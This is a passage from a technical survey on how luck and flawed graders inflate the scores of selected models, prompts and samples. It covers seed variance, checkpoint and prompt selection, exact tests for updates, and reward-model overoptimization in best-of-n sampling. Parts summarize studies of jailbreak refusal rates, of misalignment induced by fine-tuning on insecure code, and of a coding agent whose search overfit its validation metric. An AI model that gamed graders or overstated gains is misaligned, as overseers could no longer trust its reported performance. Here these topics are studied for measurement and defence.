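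Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained a 35-billion-parameter Greek model with three seeds, and its scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely, and its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Changing the seed affected the score more than any recipe change they tested in single runs. One recipe change they tested was training on 15,607 examples chosen for the structure of their reasoning. The resulting model scored 69.5, compared with 69.0 for a model trained on the same number of random examples.

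To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two recipes at the 5% significance level, a developer needs roughly this many runs of each:

2 × (3.24 σ / Δ)²

With a standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds, Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 11 runs per recipe to confirm a 6.3-point effect and about 40 to confirm a 3.2-point effect. A second training phase that added examples without reasoning lowered the score by 6.9 points, and this effect did hold up across 15 separately trained models.

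Their results, two scores near 76 and one of 68.7, look more like two ordinary runs and one failure than like three draws from a normal distribution. If a third of runs score 68.7 and the rest score 76.3, the standard deviation is 3.6 points, and the formula for a normal distribution predicts that the best of 64 runs will beat the average by 8.4 points. But the best run can beat the average by at most 2.5 points. Three runs are enough to get most of that gain, since at least one avoids the failure 96% of the time.

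Other traits hardly varied with the seed. All three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, and their typical reasoning lengths ranged from 132 to 152 words. Choosing among these runs could therefore change accuracy but not the language of the reasoning.

The seed can also affect whether a failure appears at all. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on code with security flaws, training that sometimes causes a model to express harmful intentions on unrelated topics. They used two seeds per model and compared the resulting models with versions trained on secure code. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three did so with only one. These counts overstate the difference between seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, one of these three, got worse by 1.34 points on a 10-point alignment scale with one seed and 2.29 with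 the other, but only the larger change was statistically significant.

In other settings, the seed has little effect. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares three training methods on three models that learn to use software tools. The standard deviation across five seeds was below one point for every combination of model and method. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports much larger variation on some standard language tasks, with standard deviations of about 4.3 points on RTE and 3.6 on COPA. No seed was consistently best across tasks, so a developer can't expect the best seed for one task to work well on others.

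A developer may be able to estimate the variation between seeds from the last checkpoints of a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) pretrained one-billion-parameter models with different starting weights or data orders. Across benchmarks, the variation between these models closely followed the variation between the last checkpoints of one run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). A small-scale ranking of pretraining datasets was also more likely to hold for larger models when the spread between datasets was large relative to this noise. Both results come from pretraining and may not carry over fully to fine-tuning.

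### The influence of the base model

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of the fine-tuning seed and the base model (the model before fine-tuning). They took 75 one-billion-parameter base models, made from 25 pretraining recipes with three seeds each. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, with different fine-tuning seeds, to produce 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 adversarial prompts 20 times, and a classifier marked which answers were refusals.

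For each pair of models, they correlated the refusal rates prompt by prompt. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a refusal rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. The researchers therefore compared each model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones to estimate its reliability, which is the correlation expected between two separate sets of 20 answers from that model. They then corrected the observed correlation r between models a and b:

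corrected correlation = r / √(r_a r_b)

where r_a and r_b are the two reliabilities.

| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model, with different fine-tuning seeds | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining recipe, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the base model nor the pretraining recipe | 0.779 |

These correlations describe whether two models fail on the same prompts. They are not the correlation ρ between candidates' scores that determines the effective number of candidates.

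The models also differed in average vulnerability, the overall rate at which they failed to refuse. The pretraining recipe explained 49% of the variance, the base model within a recipe 32% and the fine-tuning seed 19%. These shares are uncertain (the 95% interval for the pretraining recipe is 12% to 70%) and depend on the grader. When a different classifier judged the same answers, the shares were 23%, 49% and 28%.

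Under the original classifier, the pretraining recipe contributed a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, the base model 2.7 and the fine-tuning seed 2.1. Random variation in sampling the answers added only 0.15 points, because each model gave more than 64,000 answers. Almost all of the difference between fine-tuning seeds would therefore remain if the models were sampled again, although some of it may be grader error. The classifier missed many refusals, and an audit against human labels lowered the estimated average vulnerability from 53% to 28%.

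### Reseeding compared with changing the recipe

A fine-tuning sweep usually starts from one base model. If only the seed varies, the relevant figure from Chang and colleagues is 2.1 points, close to the 2.5 points in the running example. If luck were negligible, the best of 64 such runs would score about 4.9 points above the average.

On a smaller test of 200 of these prompts, with one answer to each, luck in the sampled answers would have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, and the lasting part of the winner's lead would fall to about 3.0 points. If each run answered each of the same 200 prompts 20 times, the lasting part would rise to about 4.7 points.

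The correlation of 0.984 suggests that models fine-tuned from one base model with different seeds differ somewhat in how often they fail, but hardly in which prompts they fail on. Chang and colleagues made 240,825 comparisons, each between two such models on a single prompt. Only one comparison had one model refusing at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10%. Reseeding can therefore find a model that refuses somewhat more often overall, but it is unlikely to fix a weakness that all the runs inherit from the base model or the training recipe.

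Changing the fine-tuning recipe can produce more varied runs. The 25 pretraining recipes are not direct evidence of this, because they differ in the text used to train the base model, and a fine-tuning sweep normally keeps the base model fixed. But Chang and colleagues also tested one change to the fine-tuning recipe, replacing the safety examples (about 13% of the data in the first stage of fine-tuning) with other public safety data.

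For models with the same base model, refusal patterns under the two datasets had a correlation of only 0.558. Switching datasets had a larger effect on where models failed than changing the pretraining seed did. Average vulnerability, as judged by the classifier, fell from 49% to 25%, which is more than 11 times the standard deviation between fine-tuning seeds.

The main comparison covered only three base models from one pretraining recipe. Nearly all the drop in correlation came from one of the two prompt sources, where the correlation was 0.390, compared with 0.821 for the other. The safety data that was replaced had included training examples from the source with the lower correlation, so a different change of data might have a smaller effect.

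Fraser and colleagues also found that the training data had a large effect. When they replaced the human-written answers in the training set with answers from the Llama model itself, the fine-tuned model was much less harmful than the one trained on the original data. Kirouane and Petrocheilos mostly compared different versions and selections of similar training data, which may be why the seed mattered more in their results.

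Recipes can differ widely in score even when the best one is only slightly better than the default. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the three methods gave a Llama model average scores of 66.9%, 66.0% and 35.6%. The best method leads the average of the three by 10.7 points but beats ordinary fine-tuning, which came second, by only 0.9. A developer should therefore compare the winner with the recipe they would have used without a sweep.

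Changing the recipe can also make grader error differ more between models. If one dataset teaches a model to apologize when it refuses and another teaches it to refuse briefly, a judge that favors apologies may give the two recipes very different scores even if they are equally safe. Runs of either recipe with different seeds would probably differ much less in how often they apologize, so the judge's bias would create smaller differences between their scores.

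## Experiments that score the winner again on unseen items

A developer can measure how much of a winner's lead is luck by scoring the winner again on items not used to choose it. Five studies from 2026 did this, two of them with trained models as the candidates. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* picked among checkpoints of the same run, while Chen and Li picked among fine-tuned models and then tested an update to the winner. Hu and Tang chose among instructions for a model with fixed weights. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, worked out how to report a score after a search over prompts. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, in *CUA-Speedrun*, let a coding agent search for the best way to shorten a benchmark.

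All five studies graded answers against a key or compared predictions with known numbers. Their second scores therefore show the effect of luck, including an accidental fit to particular questions, but not the bias of a language model acting as judge.

### Choosing a checkpoint from one run

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* covers 75 runs that trained open models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics or commonsense questions. Each run produced between 10 and 31 checkpoints. In the median run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 points higher than the worst. On average, the best checkpoint also scored almost a point higher than the final one, so selecting a checkpoint appears worthwhile.

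The researchers split the test questions into halves, picked the checkpoint with the most correct answers on one half, and compared it with the run's final checkpoint on both halves. Averaged over 200 random splits, the chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the half used to pick it. On the other half it led by only 0.05 points (95% interval −0.22 to 0.34), so about 96% of the apparent gain was luck.

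The final checkpoint is hard to beat because it has had the most training. Picking a checkpoint by score may still do better than picking one from the run at random, and the formulas for the winner's lead are based on that comparison.

The researchers then varied the number of questions behind the choice. Using 60 of the mathematics runs, they chose checkpoints on one set of questions and tested them on another. They compared three rules:

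- Accuracy: keep the checkpoint with the most correct answers.
- Agreement: keep the checkpoint that most often gives the most common answer among all the run's checkpoints. This needs no answer key.
- Loss: keep the checkpoint that finds the reference answers least surprising, as measured by its average prediction error on each word fragment.

They repeated the experiment on 12 new commonsense runs, after fixing the whole procedure before training began.

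| Runs | Rule | Lead over the final checkpoint, choosing on 32 questions | Lead when choosing on the full set | 95% interval for the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Accuracy | −0.31 | 0.01 | −0.33 to 0.35 |
| Mathematics | Agreement | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.08 to 0.37 |
| Mathematics | Loss | −0.75 | −0.70 | −1.37 to −0.09 |
| Commonsense | Accuracy | −0.78 | 0.09 | −0.06 to 0.22 |
| Commonsense | Agreement | −0.15 | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.28 |
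| Commonsense | Loss | −1.38 | −0.96 | −1.38 to −0.26 |

(All figures are in points on the separate test questions. The full set had 305 to 313 questions for mathematics and 1,024 for commonsense.)

With 32 questions, every selection rule did worse on average than keeping the final checkpoint. If two checkpoints disagree on 10% of questions, chance variation in the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 5.6 points on 32 questions and 1.8 points on 305. A developer with a small set will therefore often replace a good final checkpoint with an earlier one that scored higher by chance.

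Choosing with more questions improved the results of the accuracy and agreement rules by 0.3 to 0.9 points, but much of that improvement only reversed the losses from using too few. All four intervals include zero, so it is still unclear whether either rule beats the final checkpoint. In the mathematics runs, choosing by accuracy helped in 9 combinations of model and training setup and hurt in 10. The mathematics intervals leave room for a gain of about a third of a point, so the study does not rule out a small benefit from choosing.

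In the mathematics runs, a larger set of questions barely helped the rule that picks the checkpoint with the lowest loss. Loss and accuracy do not always improve together during training, so that checkpoint may not give the most correct answers. For a developer who wants correct answers, this mismatch is grader error, which more questions do not remove.

### Testing an update to the winner

A developer who trains a chosen model further must decide whether the update is an improvement. Chen and Li asked whether the developer can make that decision with the same items used to choose the current model.

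Reusing the items requires fewer new answers because the developer already has the incumbent's answers. A developer who has 256 old items and can collect 256 new answers can compare the two models on all 256 old items, but on only 128 fresh items, because both models have to answer each fresh one.

Reuse sounds unsafe, since the incumbent won partly because those items happened to suit it. But its luck works against the update:

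measured gain − true gain = update's luck − incumbent's luck

Suppose an incumbent scored 82% on the selection items but would average 80% on fresh ones. An equally good update that didn't benefit from the same luck would average 80% on the selection items and look two points worse. The winner's curse therefore makes a false upgrade harder to certify, as long as luck on those items raises the update's score less than it raised the incumbent's.

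A low average is not enough for a guarantee, because a worthless update could still get a lucky score. Chen and Li therefore used an exact version of McNemar's test, which counts only the items on which the two models disagree. Let b be the number the update repaired, c the number it broke, and m = b + c. If repairs and breaks were equally likely, the chance of at least b repairs would be

p = 2⁻ᵐ Σ C(m, r)

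where the sum runs from r = b to m, and C(m, r) counts the ways to choose r items out of m. The developer accepts the update if p is at most 0.05. With 10 disagreements this takes at least nine repairs, because eight or more heads in 10 coin flips has a probability of 5.5%.

An update no better than the incumbent provably has at most a 5% chance of passing, even after selection on the same items. The proof allows any correlation between the candidates' answers to the same item. It relies on the incumbent having been wrong on every item the update repaired and right on every item it broke. A candidate therefore scored higher, and was more likely to win the sweep, if the update broke more of its answers and repaired fewer. Knowing that the incumbent won makes repairs less likely, which lowers the chance that such an update passes.

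The guarantee requires the developer to decide, before seeing any selection scores, how each candidate would be updated, including the data, settings and random seed. Only the winner's update has to be trained. A developer who reads the incumbent's mistakes on the selection items and designs an update to fix them breaks this condition. The update may correct those mistakes without improving performance on any other items. Chen and Li give an example in which the guarantee fails because the update was chosen using the selection items.

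The items must also be independent draws. The 5% applies to one update, so if a developer tested 20 worthless updates independently, the chance of accepting at least one could reach 64%.

To measure the effect, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B to produce grammatical forms of words, and Qwen3-8B to sort messages from bank customers into 77 categories. Each trial picked the best of three models on 256 items and then trained an update from it. The winners' scores were too high by an average of 2.2 points on the word task and 1.7 on the bank messages. The expected-maximum formula gives about 2.6 and 2.3 points for three equally good models whose scores have independent chance errors. The updates' scores on the same items were too high by only about half a point, so comparing updates with winners on those items understated the updates' gains by 1.7 and 1.2 points.

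Half of the 112 updates followed a recipe meant to help, and the other half followed recipes meant to cause forgetting or overfitting. The table compares three ways of deciding which updates to accept.

| Decision rule | Helpful recipes accepted | Harmful recipes accepted | Final accuracy, word task | Final accuracy, bank messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test with reused items | 48 of 56 | 1 of 56 | 62.0% | 79.0% |
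| Exact test on fresh items only | 49 of 56 | 0 of 56 | 62.3% | 78.8% |
| Accept any higher average score | 56 of 56 | 4 of 56 | 62.8% | 79.5% |

The one update labeled harmful that passed the reuse test improved accuracy by 1.9 points on separate test items. The experiment did not settle whether reused or fresh items lead to better final models. Of 112 earlier updates that were all improvements, the reuse test accepted 99 and the fresh test accepted 86. That comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers made it retrospectively.

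Accepting any higher score gave the best accuracy on both tasks, even though this rule would let through a third to a half of updates that change nothing. The rule did well here because the helpful recipes gained 10 to 12 points on average and the test easily caught most of the harmful ones. The exact test is more useful to a developer who wants to avoid a bad upgrade, even if that means missing some good ones.

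### Twenty rounds on the same questions

Hu and Tang studied a loop that chooses a language model's instruction up to 20 times in a row. In each round, the loop gives the model its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and the model writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores them on a fixed selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions and keeps the best version if it beats the current one. Hu and Tang scored the final instruction on 600 held-out questions.

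They wrote down their hypotheses before the main runs and used eight random seeds per setting. The tasks were TREC, which involves classifying questions by the type of answer they need, the bank messages that Chen and Li used, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

| Task and model size | Overstatement with 16 questions | Overstatement with 256 | Real gain with 16 questions | Real gain with 256 |
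|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Bank messages, 1.5B | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

(Overstatement is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy. Real gain is its held-out accuracy minus that of the starting instruction. All figures are in points.)

The loops overstated their final accuracy by 13 to 20 points when they used 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points when they used 256. On the bank messages, the score on 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

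A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, where some rewrites were much better than others. It made no clear difference to real gains on the other two tasks. A more accurate test can help the developer find a good candidate only if the model has written one.

Most of the overstatement appeared early. Changes accepted in the first round with 16 questions looked 9.1 points better than they were. The researchers' model of selection under noise predicted 9.0, although it missed by several points on individual tasks. Relative to the starting instruction, the current instruction's score was too high by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20. Reusing the same questions therefore nearly doubled the error, far less than the worst-case bounds for adaptive searches allow.

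The original instructions were a single sentence, such as "Classify the question," so they were easy to improve. When Hu and Tang used the newer Qwen3.5-4B, about all of the final gain came in the first round. They then restarted the loop from an instruction that was already competent. Over eight seeds with 16 questions, the gains measured by the loop averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on the bank messages, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and 0.2 points. They had planned only four of those seeds and added the others after seeing the first results, so the exact figures are exploratory.

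### Two prompt optimizers

The overstatement could have been specific to this simple loop, so Hu and Tang also tested two published tools. GEPA keeps a pool of instructions, writes new ones by analyzing mistakes, and returns the one with the best validation score. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of instructions at the start, then searches among them. In both tests, Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks and a 27-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions.

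| Search and task | Reported gain with 16 questions | Real gain with 16 | Reported gain with 256 | Real gain with 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, bank messages | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from a strong start, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from a strong start, bank messages | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
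| MIPROv2, bank messages | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

(Figures are averages over five seeds, in points.)

GEPA chooses among instructions by their scores on validation questions. With 16 questions, those scores overstated its gains by 19 to 27 points. GEPA's published gains come from separate test sets, so this result does not imply that they are inflated.

Using more validation questions did not clearly raise GEPA's gains on unseen questions, because it left less of the budget for new candidates. Starting from a one-sentence instruction, GEPA produced 91 candidates with 16 validation questions and 9 with 256 on the same budget. The more accurate selection roughly made up for having fewer candidates.

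MIPROv2 gives a cleaner test of selection because it considered almost the same instructions at both validation set sizes. On TREC, using 256 questions instead of 16 doubled the real gain but required 16 times as much evaluation. Small validation sets also produce ties. Three of the ten MIPROv2 runs with 16 questions ended with six to nine candidates sharing the top score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the original instruction.

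### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If most rewrites make the model worse, a loop might do better by requiring stronger evidence before it accepts one. Hu and Tang compared the rule of keeping any improvement with three stricter rules. The first is a significance test, the same exact test that Chen and Li used. The second, select-then-confirm, picks the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half. The third, the pilot-based rule, uses an earlier experiment to estimate how good rewrites usually are, shrinks each measured gain based on that estimate, and accepts a change only if the estimated true gain is positive.

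| Task and model size | Keep any improvement | Significance test | Select-then-confirm | Pilot-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| Bank messages, 1.5B | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

(Real gains over the whole run with 16 selection questions, in points.)

None of the stricter rules beat the simple one overall. The pilot-based rule ended 2.1 points lower than the simple rule on average, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to 0.1, so a substantial benefit is unlikely. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower, which could be due to chance.

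The significance test missed most of the available gain on TREC. With 16 questions, a rewrite can pass only if it fixes at least five more questions than it breaks, a measured gain of 31 points. In eight TREC runs with the smaller model, the test accepted two changes in total, while the simple rule accepted 22.

The stricter rules did work for single decisions on fresh questions. With 16 questions, keeping any change that improved the score lowered held-out accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, while the pilot-based rule raised it by 0.28 points. It helped mostly by accepting fewer changes (8% instead of 44%), and more than half of those it accepted were still harmful.

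One possible reason this advantage disappeared over whole runs is lock-in, where the current instruction's inflated score makes it harder for later rewrites to replace it. Hu and Tang did not isolate this effect. Drawing new selection questions every round prevents lock-in, but in a small test with three seeds it did not raise the final gain.

### Reporting the gain after a search

A developer who can't prevent the overstatement can still correct the reported number. Hu and Tang set aside an audit set of questions that the loop never used for selection, and used it only to compare the starting instruction with the current one after 19 rounds. The table shows how far each estimate was from the gain measured on 300 other held-out questions.

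| Estimate of the gain | Average overstatement, 16 selection questions | Typical error, 16 selection questions | Typical error, 256 selection questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own scores | 10.8 | 15.5 | 4.7 |
| The loop's scores, shrunk for luck | 0.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Audit with 16 questions | 0.0 | 10.7 | 12.3 |
| Audit with 64 questions | 0.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Audit with 128 questions | −0.1 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

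(Figures are in points. Typical error is the root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily.)

With 16 selection questions, a 64-question audit cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The audit needed 128 extra answers, a tenth of the number the loop used to test candidates. But the remaining error is almost as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points. Confirming a gain of a few points would take several hundred audit questions.

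Shrinking the loop's own scores requires no extra evaluation and removed most of the average overstatement. But it overcorrected on TREC and undercorrected on the other tasks, because it can't account for an error that all the candidates share.

When the selection set had 256 questions, the score reported by the loop was more accurate than the score from a 64-question audit. The overstatement had shrunk to 1.8 points, and the small audit added more error by chance than it removed. A developer with a large selection set therefore needs a large audit set too.

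An audit also uses up questions that could have helped with the choice. Zhang and colleagues propose a method called SIREN that uses each question for both selection and evaluation. After the search ends, the developer freezes a shortlist of prompts and takes a pool of questions that the search never used. SIREN randomly splits the pool in two, gives each prompt a weight based on its score on one part, and calculates the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other part. It repeats this over many splits and averages the results.

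The result estimates how well the selection procedure performs on new questions, which can differ from the winning prompt's own performance. Zhang and colleagues also derive confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in the selection step. An interval for the winner alone omits that uncertainty because it treats the winner as fixed in advance. In their experiments on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, including it sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default.

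The weights come from a softmax, so a prompt with score s gets a weight proportional to exp(s/τ), and a smaller τ puts more weight on the top scorer. The theory requires smooth weights like these and does not directly cover a developer who keeps only the winner. In the main experiments, τ is 1 and scores lie between 0 and 1, so prompts that score 80% and 70% get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. The reported figure is therefore close to the average of the whole shortlist. At τ = 0.01, the better prompt would get nearly all the weight, and the estimate would be closer to the figure that a developer who keeps only the top scorer needs.

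The confidence intervals are also calculated for a fixed shortlist, so they do not show how much the result would change if the developer ran the whole search again.

### A search that fitted its own validation set

Aggarwal and colleagues built a benchmark for agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. Running every task is expensive, so they wanted a small set of tasks that would predict a model's score on the full benchmark. As a side experiment, they asked a coding agent to find a good method for choosing the tasks and predicting the full score.

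The coding agent had results from six models on 107 tasks, and every method had to use exactly 32 of those tasks. For each method, the researchers left out one model at a time, fitted the method to the other five, and measured its error in predicting the sixth. The coding agent saw only this validation error and could revise its method. The researchers kept a seventh model out of the search.

Over 34 methods, validation error fell from 2.43 to 0.01 points, while error on the seventh model went from 3.90 to 4.00. Leaving out one model at a time did not prevent overfitting for long, because errors on the same six models guided every revision. The seventh model was the only one outside the search, so its error is a rough measure of performance on unseen models, but it did not improve as the validation error did.

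The drop is surprisingly large for such a small search. One likely reason is that each validation error summarized predictions for only six models, so the coding agent had few numbers to fit.

### What carries over to fine-tuning runs

Luck should affect the choice among fine-tuned models as it does the choice among prompts, because its effect depends on how many items are used to pick the winner and how often the candidates disagree on them, whether the candidates differ in weights or instructions.

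The size of the real gains is much less likely to carry over to fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned model may have less room for improvement than a one-sentence instruction. Checkpoints from a single run are also a poor guide to differences between runs, because runs with different data can differ far more.

Overfitting could be worse in fine-tuning than in Hu and Tang's main experiments. They took the mistakes that guided each rewrite from a separate pool of 256 questions, so the model writing the instructions never saw the selection questions. In fine-tuning, a developer might read a model's failures on the selection set and add similar examples to the training data, which fits the next run directly to that set.

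Enlarging the selection set is probably more worthwhile for fine-tuning than for prompt search. Testing accounts for much of the cost of a prompt search, so in GEPA, using more questions meant testing fewer candidates. Fine-tuning a model usually costs much more than testing it, so a developer can often add thousands of questions for less than the price of a few more runs.

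## What best-of-n experiments on answers show about flawed graders

Scoring the winner again on fresh items shows how much luck raised its score, but doesn't correct the grader's errors. An experiment on the effect of those errors has to vary the number of candidates, choose among them with a grader that keeps making the same mistakes, and separately measure the quality the grader is supposed to measure. Researchers have done this with best-of-n sampling.

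These experiments show how what gets selected for can change as n grows, but not how large the change would be in a sweep of fine-tuning runs, because the candidates are answers rather than trained models.

### The rise and fall of the target

Human judgments are too expensive to collect for every n, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model to define the target. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and they used these comparisons to train the graders, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. For each n, a grader picked one of n answers and the gold model scored it.

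The average gold score first rose with n and then fell, while the grader's own score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over a single answer followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial slope and β sets how quickly the curve bends down. The slope is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at

d* = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β)

The gain reaches three quarters of its peak at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence, and it falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. If the peak is at 6 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,100 answers, then picking from 11 gives three quarters of the peak gain and picking from about 70 billion gives none.

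Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. Independent, normally distributed grader error would not produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to extremal Goodhart, meaning that as n grows, the chosen answers become less like those the grader was trained on.

Larger graders had a smaller β, and their peaks came later and higher. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, since graders trained on fewer were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many new comparisons helped, but going through the same comparisons four times did not. When a larger model wrote the answers, selection produced a smaller gain, which peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

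Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of training data more precisely. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, graders with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. They also proved a limit on the gain in a simplified model where the true quality of answers is independent and normally distributed:

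gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the grader, and p is the chance that an answer suits a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so the grader can do no better than find the best of those 2pM.

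In the experiments, the peak gain grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M), which rises by only 40% when M goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest grader, ln M fitted almost as well, but M and √M fitted much worse. In this setting, a developer would need far more training data to raise the peak noticeably.

### The hacking threshold

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use the term "hacking threshold" for the point where the target starts to fall. Beyond it, the grader's score and the KL divergence still rise, but the expected target is lower than at the threshold.

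The threshold can be surprisingly low. Suppose a fraction δ of candidates are worthless but get the highest scores, and the grader ranks all the others perfectly. Let the quality of each of the others equal its percentile, from 0 to 1. The expected quality of the winner is then

[n/(n + 1)] (1 − δ)ⁿ⁺¹

which peaks near n = 1/√δ.

| Worthless candidates ranked at the top | Best n | Expected quality at best n | Expected quality at n = 64 |
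|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 9 or 10 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| 0.1% | 31 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Khalaf and colleagues propose a method called HedgeTune for finding the best n. It starts from a sample of candidates that have both a grader score and a target score, and converts the grader scores to percentiles u. If T(u) is the average target at percentile u, the expected target of the winner stops rising or falling where

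∫₀¹ T(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

They also state a theorem that the expected target has at most one turning point as n grows, but it doesn't hold for every bounded target, as they claim. Suppose candidates are good if they rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. The chance of picking a good one is 40% with one candidate, 61% with three, 5% with 50 and 63% with 1,000. The theorem does hold if T(u) itself has at most one turning point. Without that assumption, a solution to the equation could be a low point, so a developer should calculate the expected target across the whole range of n.

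Khalaf and colleagues tested small trained graders on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. As selection grew stronger, the target often rose and then fell, and HedgeTune found settings that avoided the fall. When a grader disagreed with the target throughout, the best setting was not to select. They also tested a softer rule that picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). In an artificial test where the grader misranked only the top 5% of answers, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than taking the top scorer once n reached around 50.

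*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes selection among right or wrong answers as a contest between the upper tails of the scores for correct and incorrect answers. More samples help if correct answers dominate the highest scores, but eventually hurt if incorrect answers do. The same contest determined whether larger sweeps favored aligned or misaligned runs in the earlier example with different spreads of scores.

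### Why average accuracy is not enough

A grader can be accurate on most candidates and still be wrong about the ones it ranks highest. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyzed how much this can cost. They measure grader error by ε², the average squared difference between the grader's score and true quality across the base model's answers. They compare each selection method with a better way of answering, and measure how far that departs from the base model by

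C = E[π*(y) / π(y)]

where π*(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y under the better method and the base model, and the average is over the better method's answers. Choosing at random from the best 1% of answers gives C = 100.

Any selection method provably falls short of the better method in some cases, by at least ¼√(Cε²). If the average error ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and C is 100, the loss is at least 0.125. An average error this small could come from an error of 0.5 on 1% of answers and none on the rest, and selection may favor exactly that 1%.

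Best-of-n can match the best possible guarantee if n is well chosen and the base model gives good answers often enough, but it can get worse past a critical n. Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare answers. Past a point set by the strength of the penalty, extra candidates no longer push it toward higher grader scores, so it avoids the later decline however large n becomes. Its worst-case loss is close to the theoretical minimum. The developer still has to choose the penalty, and the guarantee doesn't make a bad grader useful. In tests on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-n but did not fall under the alternative.

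### Language models as judges

The graders in most of these experiments were reward models. In 2026, several studies used language models as judges, which is closer to the running example, but these studies had far fewer candidates.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), two language models chose among 4 to 40 answers, and a larger model that took no part in the selection scored their choices. The average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 with 40, with no sign of a decline. However, one of the two selecting models belonged to the same family as the scorer, so they may have made some of the same mistakes.

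Other results were less favorable. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used GPT-5 to choose among four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. GPT-5's choices achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, and it gave two answers the same score in about 67% of comparisons. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking directly which was better raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) likewise found judges less reliable at picking the one sound result from a group than at comparing two.

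A judge's accuracy on a fixed test may not predict how well it works under optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained writing models on the preferences of two kinds of judge. The kind that agreed less with a gold evaluator produced better writing models in seven of eight matched settings. That result comes from training rather than selection, and a follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

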